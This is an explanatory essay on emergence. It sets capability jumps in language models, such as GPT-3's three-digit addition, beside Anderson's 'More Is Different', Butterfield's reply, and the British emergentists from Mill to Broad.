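# "More Is Different": philosophical accounts of emergence and the capability jumps of language models

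## Sudden gains in language models and the question they raise

In philosophy and the sciences, emergence means that a whole has properties that are hard to foresee from its parts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) gives the ant colony and the market price as examples. Since about 2022, artificial intelligence researchers have also used the word more narrowly, for abilities that small language models lack and large ones have, often with performance rising steeply in between. They borrowed it partly from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. It is not obvious which of the older arguments about emergence apply to language models.

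### Language models, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, where a piece may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. It writes by picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nearly all current language models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

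Training sets the parameters, which start out random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the piece that comes next. It repeats this with more text an enormous number of times. Nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees (CSET's example) or the rules of addition. Developers find out what a trained network can do by testing it.

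Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. For a text of $n$ pieces it is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that in fact stood at position $i$. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Loss lumps together everything that occurs in text: spelling, gossip, chemistry, sums. To look at one ability alone, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

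A scaling law is an empirical formula for how loss falls as scale grows, where scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. A simple version for parameters is $L \approx aN^{-b}$, where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to measurements. Ten times as many parameters then multiplies the loss by $10^{-b}$ at any starting size, and the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that real measurements stay close to such lines over several orders of magnitude. It compares data, parameters and computation to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the yield.

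### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Scores on a single benchmark can behave quite differently. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested a family of eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. One test was three-digit addition. The researchers randomly drew 2,000 pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, posed each sum as a plain-English question after 50 solved examples, and counted only exactly correct answers.

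The models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The score was about 1 percent at 6 billion, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. This is a capability jump, meaning a steep rise in a model's score on a task over a small range of scale, after little or no improvement at smaller scales.

Memorised answers explain very little of the model's success at arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 addition problems in the test and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers also looked like calculation errors, such as failing to carry a 1.

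In the same experiment, accuracy rose steeply at a larger model size when the sums were longer. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model already got about half the sums right and the 175-billion-parameter model got all of them, but on four-digit addition the larger model got only about a quarter right. Scores also depended on how many solved examples the prompt included. On three-digit addition, the largest model scored 80 percent with 50 examples, 66 percent with one and 34 percent with none. No model between 13 and 175 billion parameters was tested, so the results don't show how accuracy rose from 8 to 80 percent between those sizes.

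A jump like this is compatible with a smooth scaling law. Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. A model could go from hopeless to good at three-digit sums without visibly changing its average loss, much as one day's weather can swing while the seasonal average barely moves. This doesn't explain why the jump comes where it does, and Ganguli and colleagues say that when and why such jumps happen is unclear.

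Current models add three-digit numbers easily, and by 2025 models much smaller than GPT-3 could reliably do at least an easy version of the task. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none specially trained in arithmetic, and got scores between 98.5 and 100 percent. Their sums involved no carrying, so the comparison with GPT-3 isn't exact, but these models are close in size to the one that failed 99 times in 100 in 2020. Longer numbers remained difficult. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the answer and found that accuracy dropped as the numbers grew, with most models making noticeable errors by 20 digits. They also mention occasional failures on two- and three-digit sums. A model that could run a short program to do the sum made few mistakes.

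### The definition of an emergent ability

The current usage of "emergent" goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and conclude from this that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. Their definition rests on a more general one, which they adapted from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and traced to Anderson, that emergence occurs when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in its behaviour. A few earlier papers, including one by Ganguli and colleagues, had already called the jumps emergent, but Wei and colleagues established the definition. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), their paper was cited more than 5,500 times within four years.

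The "thus" in the definition is unjustified, because an ability can be absent in small models and present in large ones and still be predictable by extrapolation. Imagine five models, each ten times the size of the one before, that score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The smallest can't do the task and the largest mostly can, yet anyone could have forecast the last score by extending the line through the first four. CSET makes the same point with basketball. A professional player has skills that he lacked at the age of five, but he acquired them gradually. Wei and colleagues clearly don't want to count such gradual gains as emergent, although their one-sentence definition includes them.

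Performance can also be unpredictable without the ability being absent from smaller models. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Extrapolation fails badly on these tasks, even though the smallest models do better than the mid-sized ones. Wei lists unpredictability as one of several things that make emergent abilities notable, separate from their definition, and this seems a clearer way to put it.

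The word "present" also needs care, because it can describe an ability at which a model usually fails. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, although the model of that size got 92 of 100 additions wrong. They require a score well above chance, and 8 percent easily qualifies because a blind guess has nearly 2,000 possible sums to choose from. The threshold also depends on the model as well as the ability. On a mixed arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues say that better training data might lower the threshold, and the small models of 2025 show that it can fall a long way.

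One episode in their paper shows how the second half can surprise experts. On the Word in Context benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected the network's design or its training objective and suggested a different architecture. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change. More scale had been enough, though GPT-3's flat results had given no sign that it would be.

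### Other meanings in use

Some writers use "emergent" differently from Wei and colleagues. Berti and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find no agreed definition and use another criterion themselves, describing the abilities as previously unobserved. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, distinguish four uses and criticize each. The table lists these uses alongside the GPT-3 case.

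| Meaning of "emergent" | Objection from Rogers and Luccioni | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Smaller models can sometimes do the task with extra help | Fits, within this family of models |
| Sudden and unpredicted | Too few model sizes to show a sharp rise; the metric may create it | Fits, on exact answers |
| Not explicitly trained for | Nobody has traced which training texts lie behind an ability | Fits, if "explicitly" means lessons in arithmetic |
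| Learned from the training data | True of any successful training | Fits trivially |

Three-digit addition meets the criterion in every row, which helps explain why it became a standard example. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what a particular writer means. The criteria in the last two rows are nearly opposites, and an ability can meet both only because "not explicitly trained for" is so loose.

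Rogers and Luccioni try to make that phrase more precise and arrive at two versions. In the first, an ability is emergent if the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned it. They know of no evidence that any ability meets this standard, and no established method for checking. In the second, an ability is emergent if the developers didn't know that the data contained it. ChatGPT's plausible (though often illegal) chess moves would then count as emergent until the developers remembered that the web contains many chess games. This is a strange result, because the model itself would not have changed.

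### New in the model or new to the observer

The chess case shows what is in dispute about capability jumps in general. On the ontological reading, a jump marks something new in the model itself. On the epistemic reading, the jump is new only relative to what observers knew, measured or could calculate. ("Ontological" refers to what exists, "epistemic" to what someone knows.)

Newness and surprise are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Suppose a family buys a house and has builders cut a back door through the kitchen wall on an agreed date. The door is new, but it surprises nobody. Later, someone strips the wallpaper in the hall and finds a cupboard that an earlier owner papered over decades ago. The family is surprised, although the house has gained nothing, and a neighbour who had once seen the floor plan wouldn't have been. To learn when the cupboard was added, one has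 to look into the history of the house, because the family's surprise shows only that they didn't know about it.

Like the astonishment, the GPT-3 scores fit more than one explanation. The 175-billion-parameter network may contain a working procedure for adding and carrying that the 6-billion-parameter network lacks altogether. The scores fit equally well if the models were getting steadily better at arithmetic all along, and the improvement was hidden by scoring that gives no credit for near misses and by the lack of models between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Mixtures are also possible. For example, something new might have formed in the larger networks at a point that a better-informed observer could have forecast.

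It also matters what the comparison is between. Each point on a GPT-3 curve is a separate network with its own training. No single network went from 8 to 80 percent along that curve, so to say that addition "appeared" at some scale is to compare siblings, and the word shouldn't suggest a moment at which something happened. (Abrupt improvement does also occur inside a single training run on some tasks, where researchers call it grokking.)

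*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related objection, that the definition of Wei and colleagues describes shifts in graphs and leaves out the mechanism inside the network. The paper imagines a world in which people only ever used models large enough for all the abilities to come easily. No one there would know that small models fail, and no graph would show a jump. This is a good argument against treating the shape of the curve as essential to emergence, since the large models in that world would do addition as well as ours do. But it doesn't support the epistemic reading, because small networks would still have failed if anyone had built them, and the large ones would still have whatever the small ones lack.

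Evidence for the ontological reading has to come from inside the networks, and some exists. Baeumel and colleagues found groups of artificial neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds of a sum largely separately. In their illustration, a model is working on 347 + 231 = 578 when the researchers replace the activity of its "units" group with activity recorded during 261 + 512 = 773. The output becomes 573, with only the last digit changed. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, swapping the units group produced the intended hybrid answer for 51 percent of one set of addition pairs. The word "new" could therefore refer to these groups. But every model in the study could already add, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that fails at addition lacks such groups or has ones that work badly.

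Even if someone showed that the failing networks have no such groups, a further disagreement would remain. The groups consist only of parameters and arithmetic, which the smaller networks also have, and it isn't clear that a rearrangement of the same ingredients should count as a new thing. Anderson's essay is about this kind of case.

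## Anderson's argument in "More Is Different"

Physicists had a similar dispute about solids. A piece of metal consists of electrons and nuclei, whose governing laws physicists have known since the 1920s. Someone who studies metals can therefore seem to be working out the consequences of other people's discoveries. Anderson (1972) argued in *More Is Different* that such work can be as fundamental as the search for the laws themselves. His four-page essay in *Science* expands a lecture he gave in California in 1967. He worked at Bell Laboratories on many-body physics, the study of large collections of interacting particles.

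### Reduction and construction

Anderson begins with a passage by the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who divided research into intensive, which looks for fundamental laws, and extensive, which uses known laws to explain phenomena. Weisskopf counted high-energy physics and a good part of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. He treated all of it as basic research, but Anderson had heard a leading materials scientist quote the passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics (the physics of solids and liquids) and urge the audience to accept that there were few or no such problems.

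Anderson shares the premise behind this conclusion. He thinks that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including minds and bodies, and he writes that he fully accepts reductionism. Reduction explains a whole by its parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them. The reverse path, which he calls construction, starts from the basic laws and works out how wholes behave. Anderson denies that success at reduction guarantees success at construction. Similarly, someone who has the printed solution to a crossword can see how each answer fits its clue, but may get nowhere with the clues alone.

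Anderson arranges the sciences in a rough hierarchy, in which the things one science studies obey the laws of the science below it. Chemistry is above many-body physics, molecular biology is above chemistry, and so on up to the social sciences, which are above psychology. But he denies that psychology is just applied biology, or biology just applied chemistry, because each level requires new laws and concepts, and finding them takes as much creativity as it did at the level below.

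The new laws Anderson has in mind are generalizations about large things, such as how sound travels through a solid, not additions to basic physics. He sets aside cases such as the cosmos as a whole, where physicists need general relativity, and maintains that simple electrodynamics and quantum theory cover nearly everything he discusses. He therefore differs from those British emergentists who believed in extra basic laws for chemistry and life.

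### The ammonia molecule

Anderson's first example is ammonia, a molecule of only four atoms. They form a pyramid, with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen carries some negative charge and the hydrogens some positive charge, so the molecule should have an electric dipole moment, a lasting separation of positive and negative charge. This puzzled Anderson as a graduate student, because a professor was teaching him that nothing has one.

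The professor's theorem applied only to stationary states, which don't change with time, and the pyramid isn't one. The nitrogen can pass between the hydrogens to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out. In classical physics it would lack the energy to do so, but quantum mechanics lets particles pass through energy barriers that they don't have enough energy to get over. Physicists call this tunnelling.

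A model with two states captures this. Branson (2013), in *The Ammonia Molecule (Maser)*, sets it out, following Richard Feynman's lectures. Write $|L\rangle$ for the molecule with its nitrogen on the left of the hydrogens and $|R\rangle$ for the molecule with its nitrogen on the right. The energy operator $H$ acts on them like this:

$$H|L\rangle = E_0|L\rangle - A|R\rangle, \qquad H|R\rangle = E_0|R\rangle - A|L\rangle$$

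Here $E_0$ is the energy the molecule would have on either side if it couldn't tunnel, and $A$ measures how strongly it tunnels. In a stationary state, $H$ does nothing except multiply the state by a number, which is the state's energy. $|L\rangle$ fails this test because $H$ mixes in some of $|R\rangle$. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting them, gives states that pass:

$$H\big(|L\rangle + |R\rangle\big) = (E_0 - A)\big(|L\rangle + |R\rangle\big), \qquad H\big(|L\rangle - |R\rangle\big) = (E_0 + A)\big(|L\rangle - |R\rangle\big)$$

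The stationary states are therefore equal superpositions of the two pyramids, in which the nitrogen is equally likely to be found on the left or the right. If the left-hand pyramid has dipole moment $-\mu$ and the right-hand one has $+\mu$, the average dipole moment in a superposition is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu) = 0$, as the professor's theorem requires.

A molecule that starts as a pyramid swings back and forth. *Capstone example*, a set of university lecture notes, uses the same model to derive a probability of $\sin^2(At/\hbar)$ for finding the nitrogen on the opposite side after a time $t$, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The molecule therefore returns to its starting point $A/\pi\hbar$ times a second. For ammonia, *Perspective* (Jansen, Bethlem and Ubachs, 2013) quotes an energy difference that corresponds to about $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ times a second,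 close to Anderson's round figure of $3 \times 10^{10}$.

The laws in this model are symmetric between left and right, since exchanging $|L\rangle$ and $|R\rangle$ everywhere leaves the equations unchanged. The stationary states share that symmetry, but the pyramid doesn't. Anderson states the general rule that a stationary state must have the symmetry of the laws of motion, because in quantum mechanics a lopsided state can always turn into its mirror image unless symmetry forbids it. He warns that he is oversimplifying. The rule has an exception when $A$ is exactly zero, because $|L\rangle$ and $|R\rangle$ are then stationary and a lopsided state can last forever.

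### Heavier molecules

Anderson next looks at bigger molecules to see whether the state of a system always keeps the symmetry of the laws. What changes from one molecule to the next is the speed of tunnelling. Inside the barrier, the quantum wave that describes the moving atoms dies away as $e^{-\kappa x}$, with

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{2m(V-E)}}{\hbar}$$

where $x$ is the distance into the barrier, $m$ the moving mass, $V$ the height of the barrier and $E$ the energy of the molecule. Each further step into the barrier reduces the wave by the same fraction, much as each extra sheet of tinted glass does with light. Adding up $\kappa$ over the whole width of the barrier gives a single number, $G$, and the inversion frequency is roughly

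$$f \approx \frac{f_0}{\pi}\,e^{-G}$$

where $f_0$ is the frequency at which the molecule vibrates on one side of the barrier. David Dennison and George Uhlenbeck published this analysis in 1932, and Jansen and colleagues still use it. For ammonia $G$ is about 6. Since $G$ grows with the square root of the mass, doubling the moving mass raises it to about 8.5 and slows inversion more than tenfold.

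Anderson's second molecule is phosphine, which has phosphorus in place of nitrogen. He says it is twice as heavy as ammonia and inverts at one-tenth of ammonia's frequency. That frequency is too high by a factor of nearly a billion. In *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule* (2016), Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko calculated an energy difference that corresponds to about three inversions a second at most. They noted that spectroscopists had been looking for phosphine's inversion for more than 80 years without finding it. Strong vibration should speed up the inversion, so the search has moved to vibrating molecules. *Search for Inversion Splitting of Phosphine* (2018) describes an experiment that found nothing, even though its spectral lines were half as wide as the predicted effect. *Symmetry classification of hyperfine rovibrational molecular phase space* (2026) puts the first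 observable inversion at a higher level of vibration than that experiment reached.

Anderson gives no source for "one-tenth". The figure may have come from applying the formula to a molecule with twice ammonia's moving mass and the same barrier, which gives about that result. But phosphine's effective mass is only about 10% larger than ammonia's, because the hydrogens do most of the moving in both molecules, and its barrier is more than five times as high and also wider. A rate of three inversions a second corresponds to a $G$ of about 29, compared with 6 for ammonia. Because $G$ is in the exponent, this difference makes inversion billions of times slower.

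The mistake does not change the order of the molecules, but it weakens the series as an illustration of "more". Ammonia and phosphine each have four atoms, as does the essay's next molecule, phosphorus trifluoride, in which fluorine replaces the hydrogen. Inversion therefore becomes unobservable with no increase in the number of atoms. Anderson adds that phosphorus trifluoride would, in theory, invert in a "reasonable time", although nobody has measured it. That also looks doubtful. As a rough estimate, if its barrier were no higher or wider than phosphine's, the heavier fluorine atoms alone would raise $G$ to nearly 80, and one inversion would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

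Anderson stops considering inversion when he reaches sugar, whose molecules have about 40 atoms. A sugar molecule can be left- or right-handed, but living organisms make only one form. At normal temperatures, neither tunnelling nor thermal motion ever turns these molecules into their mirror images. He describes the symmetry laws as broken but not repealed. The laws still apply equally to both forms, and a chemist who synthesizes sugar near thermal equilibrium gets equal amounts of each.

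### Crystals, superconductors and the infinite limit

A system has broken symmetry when its state has less symmetry than the laws that govern it. This happens in nonliving matter such as crystals. Many crystals have a dipole moment in every unit cell, the small block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal, and these moments add up. A crystal with all its moments reversed would have the same energy. But Anderson points out that the crystal is too large for any thermal or quantum process to reverse it in a time comparable to the age of the universe.

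The number of parts does matter here. As a crude model, suppose that the cells can only reverse all together and that each additional cell halves the rate. Ten cells then slow the reversal about a thousandfold, and a hundred cells slow it by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Even a grain of salt has more than $10^{15}$ cells, so the $A$ of the two-state model is effectively zero for a crystal, although it would be exactly zero only with infinitely many cells.

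This is the limit $N \to \infty$, where $N$ is the number of particles, and Anderson calls it essential as well as convenient. Matter undergoes mathematically sharp phase transitions only in this limit. A phase transition is a sharp change in the organisation of a large system as a controlling quantity, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Anderson uses the atomic nucleus to show that the limit also matters for small systems. Physicists long pictured the nucleus as a featureless ball before discovering that it can have the shape of a football or a plate. Strictly, ten particles whirling about each other have no definite shape. Physicists work out how a large body of that shape would rotate and vibrate, and recognise an imperfect version of the same pattern in the nucleus. Anderson writes that a computer starting from the fundamental laws would have to solve a problem with infinitely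 many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite system to get this result, and he calls both steps impossible.

Broken symmetry also produces new behaviour. A crystal's energy is lowest when its atoms keep fixed positions relative to each other, so the crystal responds to a push as one body. Pushing one end of a steel ruler therefore moves the other end. A single iron atom has no property corresponding to this rigidity.

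The essay's most striking example is superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some metals at low temperatures. Like the order of a crystal, it comes from a broken symmetry, but one far harder to picture. By Anderson's count, physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed for 30 years before they explained it. The 1957 explanation by John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer added no new fundamental law.

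Physicists continued to disagree about the status of such work. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) quotes two colleagues, Marvin Goldberger and Wolfgang Panofsky, who had written that branches of physics other than particle physics apply fundamental laws and don't search for them. He asks what broken symmetry is if it isn't fundamental. Part of the disagreement is over the word "fundamental". If a law is fundamental when other laws follow from it, Goldberger and Panofsky are right, as Anderson had already granted in 1972. Anderson uses the word for ideas as deep and widely applicable as any in physics.

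### Difficulty and novelty

Anderson claims that the behaviour of large systems is extremely hard to derive from the basic laws, and also that entirely new properties appear in them. Neither claim implies the other. The exact position of every stone in a heap of gravel is extremely hard to calculate, but it isn't a new kind of property, and a new property might be easy to derive.

Superconductivity is good evidence that deriving such behavior from the underlying laws is difficult, but not that it is impossible, since theorists eventually derived it. It also can't show that theorists would have failed to predict superconductivity from those laws, because experimenters found it in 1911, before anyone knew them. Ammonia counts against a strong version of the claim. Sousa-Silva and colleagues recount that theorists predicted an observable effect of the molecule's inversion in 1932, and experimenters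 detected it in 1934.

Anderson answers by challenging the reader to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without using the lopsided pyramid, even though no stationary state has that shape. The two-state model supports him to some extent, since it starts from $|L\rangle$ and $|R\rangle$. His point is reasonable, but it concerns which concepts a derivation needs, and a derivation that uses the idea of a pyramid is still a derivation.

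The crystal is a much better example of novelty than the molecules. Anderson closes the essay with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money. Hemingway's reply seems to fit the molecules, since ammonia and sugar differ only in degree. The inversion rate gets smaller and smaller, and "never" means only that nobody could wait long enough to see sugar invert. The crystal's rigidity is different in kind, because rigidity isn't defined for a single atom. But every real crystal is finite, and if the symmetry breaks exactly only in an infinite one, it isn't obvious that real crystals fully have the new property.

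Anderson's claim about difficulty fits the case of three-digit addition in GPT-3 well. Nobody doubts reduction here, because the network consists of simple arithmetic operations and its developers can inspect every one. But the developers had no way to work out from the training procedure at what size the score would jump. Anderson's claim about novelty would require the larger network to have a counterpart to rigidity, a property that researchers can define and that the smaller network lacks. The scores alone don't identify such a property.

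### Butterfield's reply

In *Less is Different*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2011) argues that novelty does not prevent derivation. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, such as the parts of a system or smaller systems of the same kind. By reduction he means deducing the claims of a higher-level theory from a lower-level theory together with definitions of the higher-level terms. He admits that emergence and reduction seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds no content to its premises. He reconciles them by taking a limit, usually of infinite size, and deducing the novel behaviour there.

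His simplest example is a roulette wheel with alternating red and black segments. If the wheel has only a few segments, a biased spin can make red much likelier than black. If it has thousands, any bias that varies smoothly around the wheel favours neighbouring red and black segments almost equally. Henri Poincaré proved that the probability of red tends to one half as the number of segments grows, for any bias with a limit on how abruptly it changes. The equal chances are new compared with the wheel with few segments, they are robust because the details of the bias don't matter, and Poincaré deduced them.

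Magnets are closer to Anderson's examples. The Ising model represents a magnet as $N$ sites, each with a "spin" that points up or down, where neighbouring spins tend to line up. If there is only one spin, its average direction $m$ in a magnetic field $h$ (in suitable units) is

$$m = \frac{e^{h} - e^{-h}}{e^{h} + e^{-h}} = \tanh h$$

which goes smoothly from $-1$ to $+1$ as the field changes direction. With many spins on a grid at a low enough temperature, neighbours hold each other in place, and most of the change happens within a narrow range around zero field. The curve gets steeper as $N$ grows. It never breaks, however large the magnet, because it comes from a finite sum of smooth terms. Only the infinite model has an actual jump.

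Butterfield uses a simpler curve, made of straight lines, to explain why this shouldn't worry anyone. The curve stays at $-1$ up to $x = -1/N$, rises in a straight line to $+1$ at $x = 1/N$, and stays there. With $N = 10$, the rise is 0.2 wide. With $N = 10^{23}$, roughly the number of atoms in a few grams of iron, it is $2 \times 10^{-23}$ wide, which is too small for any instrument to distinguish from zero. The curve for a large finite magnet is therefore almost the same as the infinite one, although only the infinite one has a break. Someone who asks only whether there is a break will miss this similarity, and may conclude that real magnets never undergo phase transitions because they have finitely many atoms.

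Butterfield discusses the physicist Leo Kadanoff's slogan "infinitely more is different". He accepts the mathematics behind it, but argues that the weaker, finite version of the behaviour is the physically real one. The water boiling in a kettle, for example, has a finite number of molecules. This makes Anderson's "two impossible things" much less mysterious. The infinite problem is often easier than the large finite one because it has no edge effects, and physicists can apply its answer to a finite system because the two answers are nearly the same.

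Even so, Butterfield's reply does less damage to the 1972 essay than the reply's title suggests. Anderson never denied that large-scale behaviour follows from the laws, only that knowing the laws is enough to work it out. The deductions in Butterfield's paper need definitions of terms such as "magnetization", and somebody has to come up with those first. Much of the creativity that Anderson describes could go into this step. Butterfield does refute the idea that whatever is entirely new must be impossible to deduce. Anderson doesn't clearly hold that view, but others go further than he does. The cosmologist George Ellis, for example, reads condensed matter physics as a case of strong emergence.

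A critic could still object that Butterfield's argument succeeds because he chose an undemanding definition of emergence. In his companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he concedes that his notion is weaker than some philosophers' proposals, and he doesn't insist on one correct use of the word. He also doesn't claim that every case of emergence permits a deduction. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), a study of emergence in theories of spacetime, draws from his work the modest lesson that emergence and reduction have no necessary connection, so showing that something is emergent doesn't settle whether it can be derived.

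### Beyond physics

Anderson is much less confident about the upper levels of his hierarchy. After crystals he turns to DNA, which is regular like a crystal but carries information because its elements vary from place to place, like the letters in a line of type. He then discusses the rhythms of living things and specialization of function, and admits that by this stage he is piling "speculation on speculation". At some point, he writes, one has to stop talking about decreasing symmetry and talk about increasing complication instead.

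Anderson then concedes that there may be no useful parallel between the way complexity appears in simple physical and chemical systems and the way it appears in "truly complex cultural and biological ones". He allows one exception, the general lesson that taking a complex system apart can be very fruitful, while building up its behaviour from the parts is likely to be all but impossible. People who cite the essay when discussing language models can therefore claim his support for that lesson, but they need separate evidence, such as phase transitions in neural networks, to extend his physics of broken symmetry to these models.

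Anderson was still cautious in a 1991 column, written when physics departments had to judge work in what he called strange fields, including neural networks. He welcomed the new "science of complexity" but feared that it might go the way of General Systems Theory, an earlier attempt at a framework for all the sciences that he considered premature and lightweight. He also described the new symmetry of a large system as an "emergent property", though the word "emergent" doesn't occur in the 1972 essay. He traced the word to nineteenth-century debates about evolution and said it referred to properties that don't already exist in a system or its substrate, giving life and consciousness as examples.

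## British emergentism from Mill to Broad

Anderson believed that one set of basic laws governs all ordinary matter, and that the behaviour of large things follows from it even where nobody can work it out. Several British philosophers and scientists who wrote between 1843 and 1925 denied this, or at least thought it might be false. In their view, matter in certain arrangements obeys further laws, which don't follow from the laws its parts obey elsewhere. They held that everything consists of matter, with no vital spirits, and that whatever is new in a living thing comes from how its matter is arranged. *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (McLaughlin 1992) gave the group its usual name.

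### Mill on adding causes

The tradition starts with John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of the *System of Logic* that he first published in 1843. Mill considers what happens when two causes act together. Suppose that one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east. The body ends up exactly where it would have been if the two forces had acted one after the other. Someone who knows what each cause does alone can therefore calculate what they do together:

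$$\text{effect of } C_1 \text{ with } C_2 \;=\; \text{effect of } C_1 + \text{effect of } C_2$$

Mill calls this principle the Composition of Causes. It holds even when the causes cancel out. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, but the stream and the drain have each had their full effect.

According to Mill, chemical combination breaks the principle. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead (a sweet, poisonous salt) isn't the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. New laws replace most of those that the ingredients obeyed separately, so chemists have to test each new combination. Mill calls the new laws heteropathic. McLaughlin and other commentators call laws homopathic when they cover effects that add up. Mill considered living bodies an even clearer case than chemical compounds.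 The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, and he thought no one could ever have inferred from knowledge of them that a tongue can taste.

Some of the old laws still hold alongside the new ones. Water weighs exactly as much as the hydrogen and oxygen that went into it. In a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill remarks that if weight had changed like the other properties, people would probably never have thought of water as a compound, because they would have seen only two gases vanish and a liquid appear. He also thought that heteropathic laws can combine in the ordinary additive way. A few simple laws of life might therefore explain very complicated facts about living things, even if those laws never followed from chemistry.

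Mill's closing example comes close to the idea, which Wei and colleagues later adapted from Steinhardt, that a change of quantity leads to a change of quality. Some heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. These effects differ in kind, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are proportional to the heat.

The weak point in Mill's account is that an effect can fail to be a sum and still be easy to calculate. Doubling the sides of a square field quadruples its area, and nobody needs a new law of nature to explain this. Mill partly recognised the problem. He wrote that chemists can't foresee the results of new combinations "at least in the present state of our knowledge", and he hoped they would find fixed rules that connect the properties of compounds with those of their elements. With such rules, chemistry could become a deductive science. He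 was firmer about life and wrote that its laws will "never be deducible" from the mere laws of the ingredients, but the failure of addition doesn't show that such a deduction is impossible.

### Lewes, Alexander and Lloyd Morgan

George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" for a distinction Mill had already drawn. In *Problems of Life and Mind*, he called effects that add up "resultants" and all others "emergents". A planet's orbit is a resultant, because it combines the planet's forward motion with its motion towards the sun. Historians usually cite the 1875 volume for the word, but the anthology *Emergence*, which reprints McLaughlin's essay, cites an earlier use in the 1874 volume.

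In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), Samuel Alexander applied the word "emergent" to qualities. He wrote that physical and chemical processes of a certain complexity have the quality of life, and that certain living processes have the quality of mind. He held that the existence of these qualities "admits no explanation" and that an investigator should accept it with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth.

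Interpreters disagree about whether Alexander believed in new forces as well as new qualities. McLaughlin thinks that Alexander's special laws of behaviour commit him to something like new forces, but admits to finding conflicting passages. The 2012 version of *Emergent Properties*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues against this reading. Alexander allowed that a calculator of unlimited ability, who knew only the laws of physics and the state of the universe before life began, might predict where all matter would later be but would still miss the new qualities. If so, Alexander's emergence makes no difference to how anything moves, and his position is closer to Anderson's than to Mill's.

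Conwy Lloyd Morgan took the opposite view in *Emergent Evolution* (1923), based on his Gifford Lectures. He argued that evolution occasionally produces something genuinely new, such as life, mind or reflective thought. In his standard chemical example, a compound of carbon and sulphur, the weight is a resultant and some of the other properties are emergent. He also held that higher-level laws change the course of lower-level events, so the atoms in a living body would move differently than they would under the lower-level laws alone. Philosophers now call this downward causation.

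### Broad's definition

C. D. Broad gives the most careful version of the theory in "Mechanism and Its Alternatives", a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Biologists were then arguing about whether living things are just complicated machines or contain an extra ingredient that dead matter lacks. Hans Driesch, an embryologist, called this ingredient an entelechy. Broad objects that nobody has isolated an entelechy, or moved one from a living man into a corpse to see which of them then behaves as if alive. He suspects that people believe in entelechies mainly because they think mechanism is the only alternative, and he offers emergence as another.

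He writes $R(A,B,C)$ for a whole whose parts $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand in a relation $R$. The theory of emergence then makes four claims:

1. Some wholes have the form $R(A,B,C)$.
2. All wholes of that form have certain characteristic properties.
3. $A$, $B$ and $C$ can also occur in wholes where the relation is different.
4. Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of $A$, $B$ and $C$ in isolation or in wholes of other forms.

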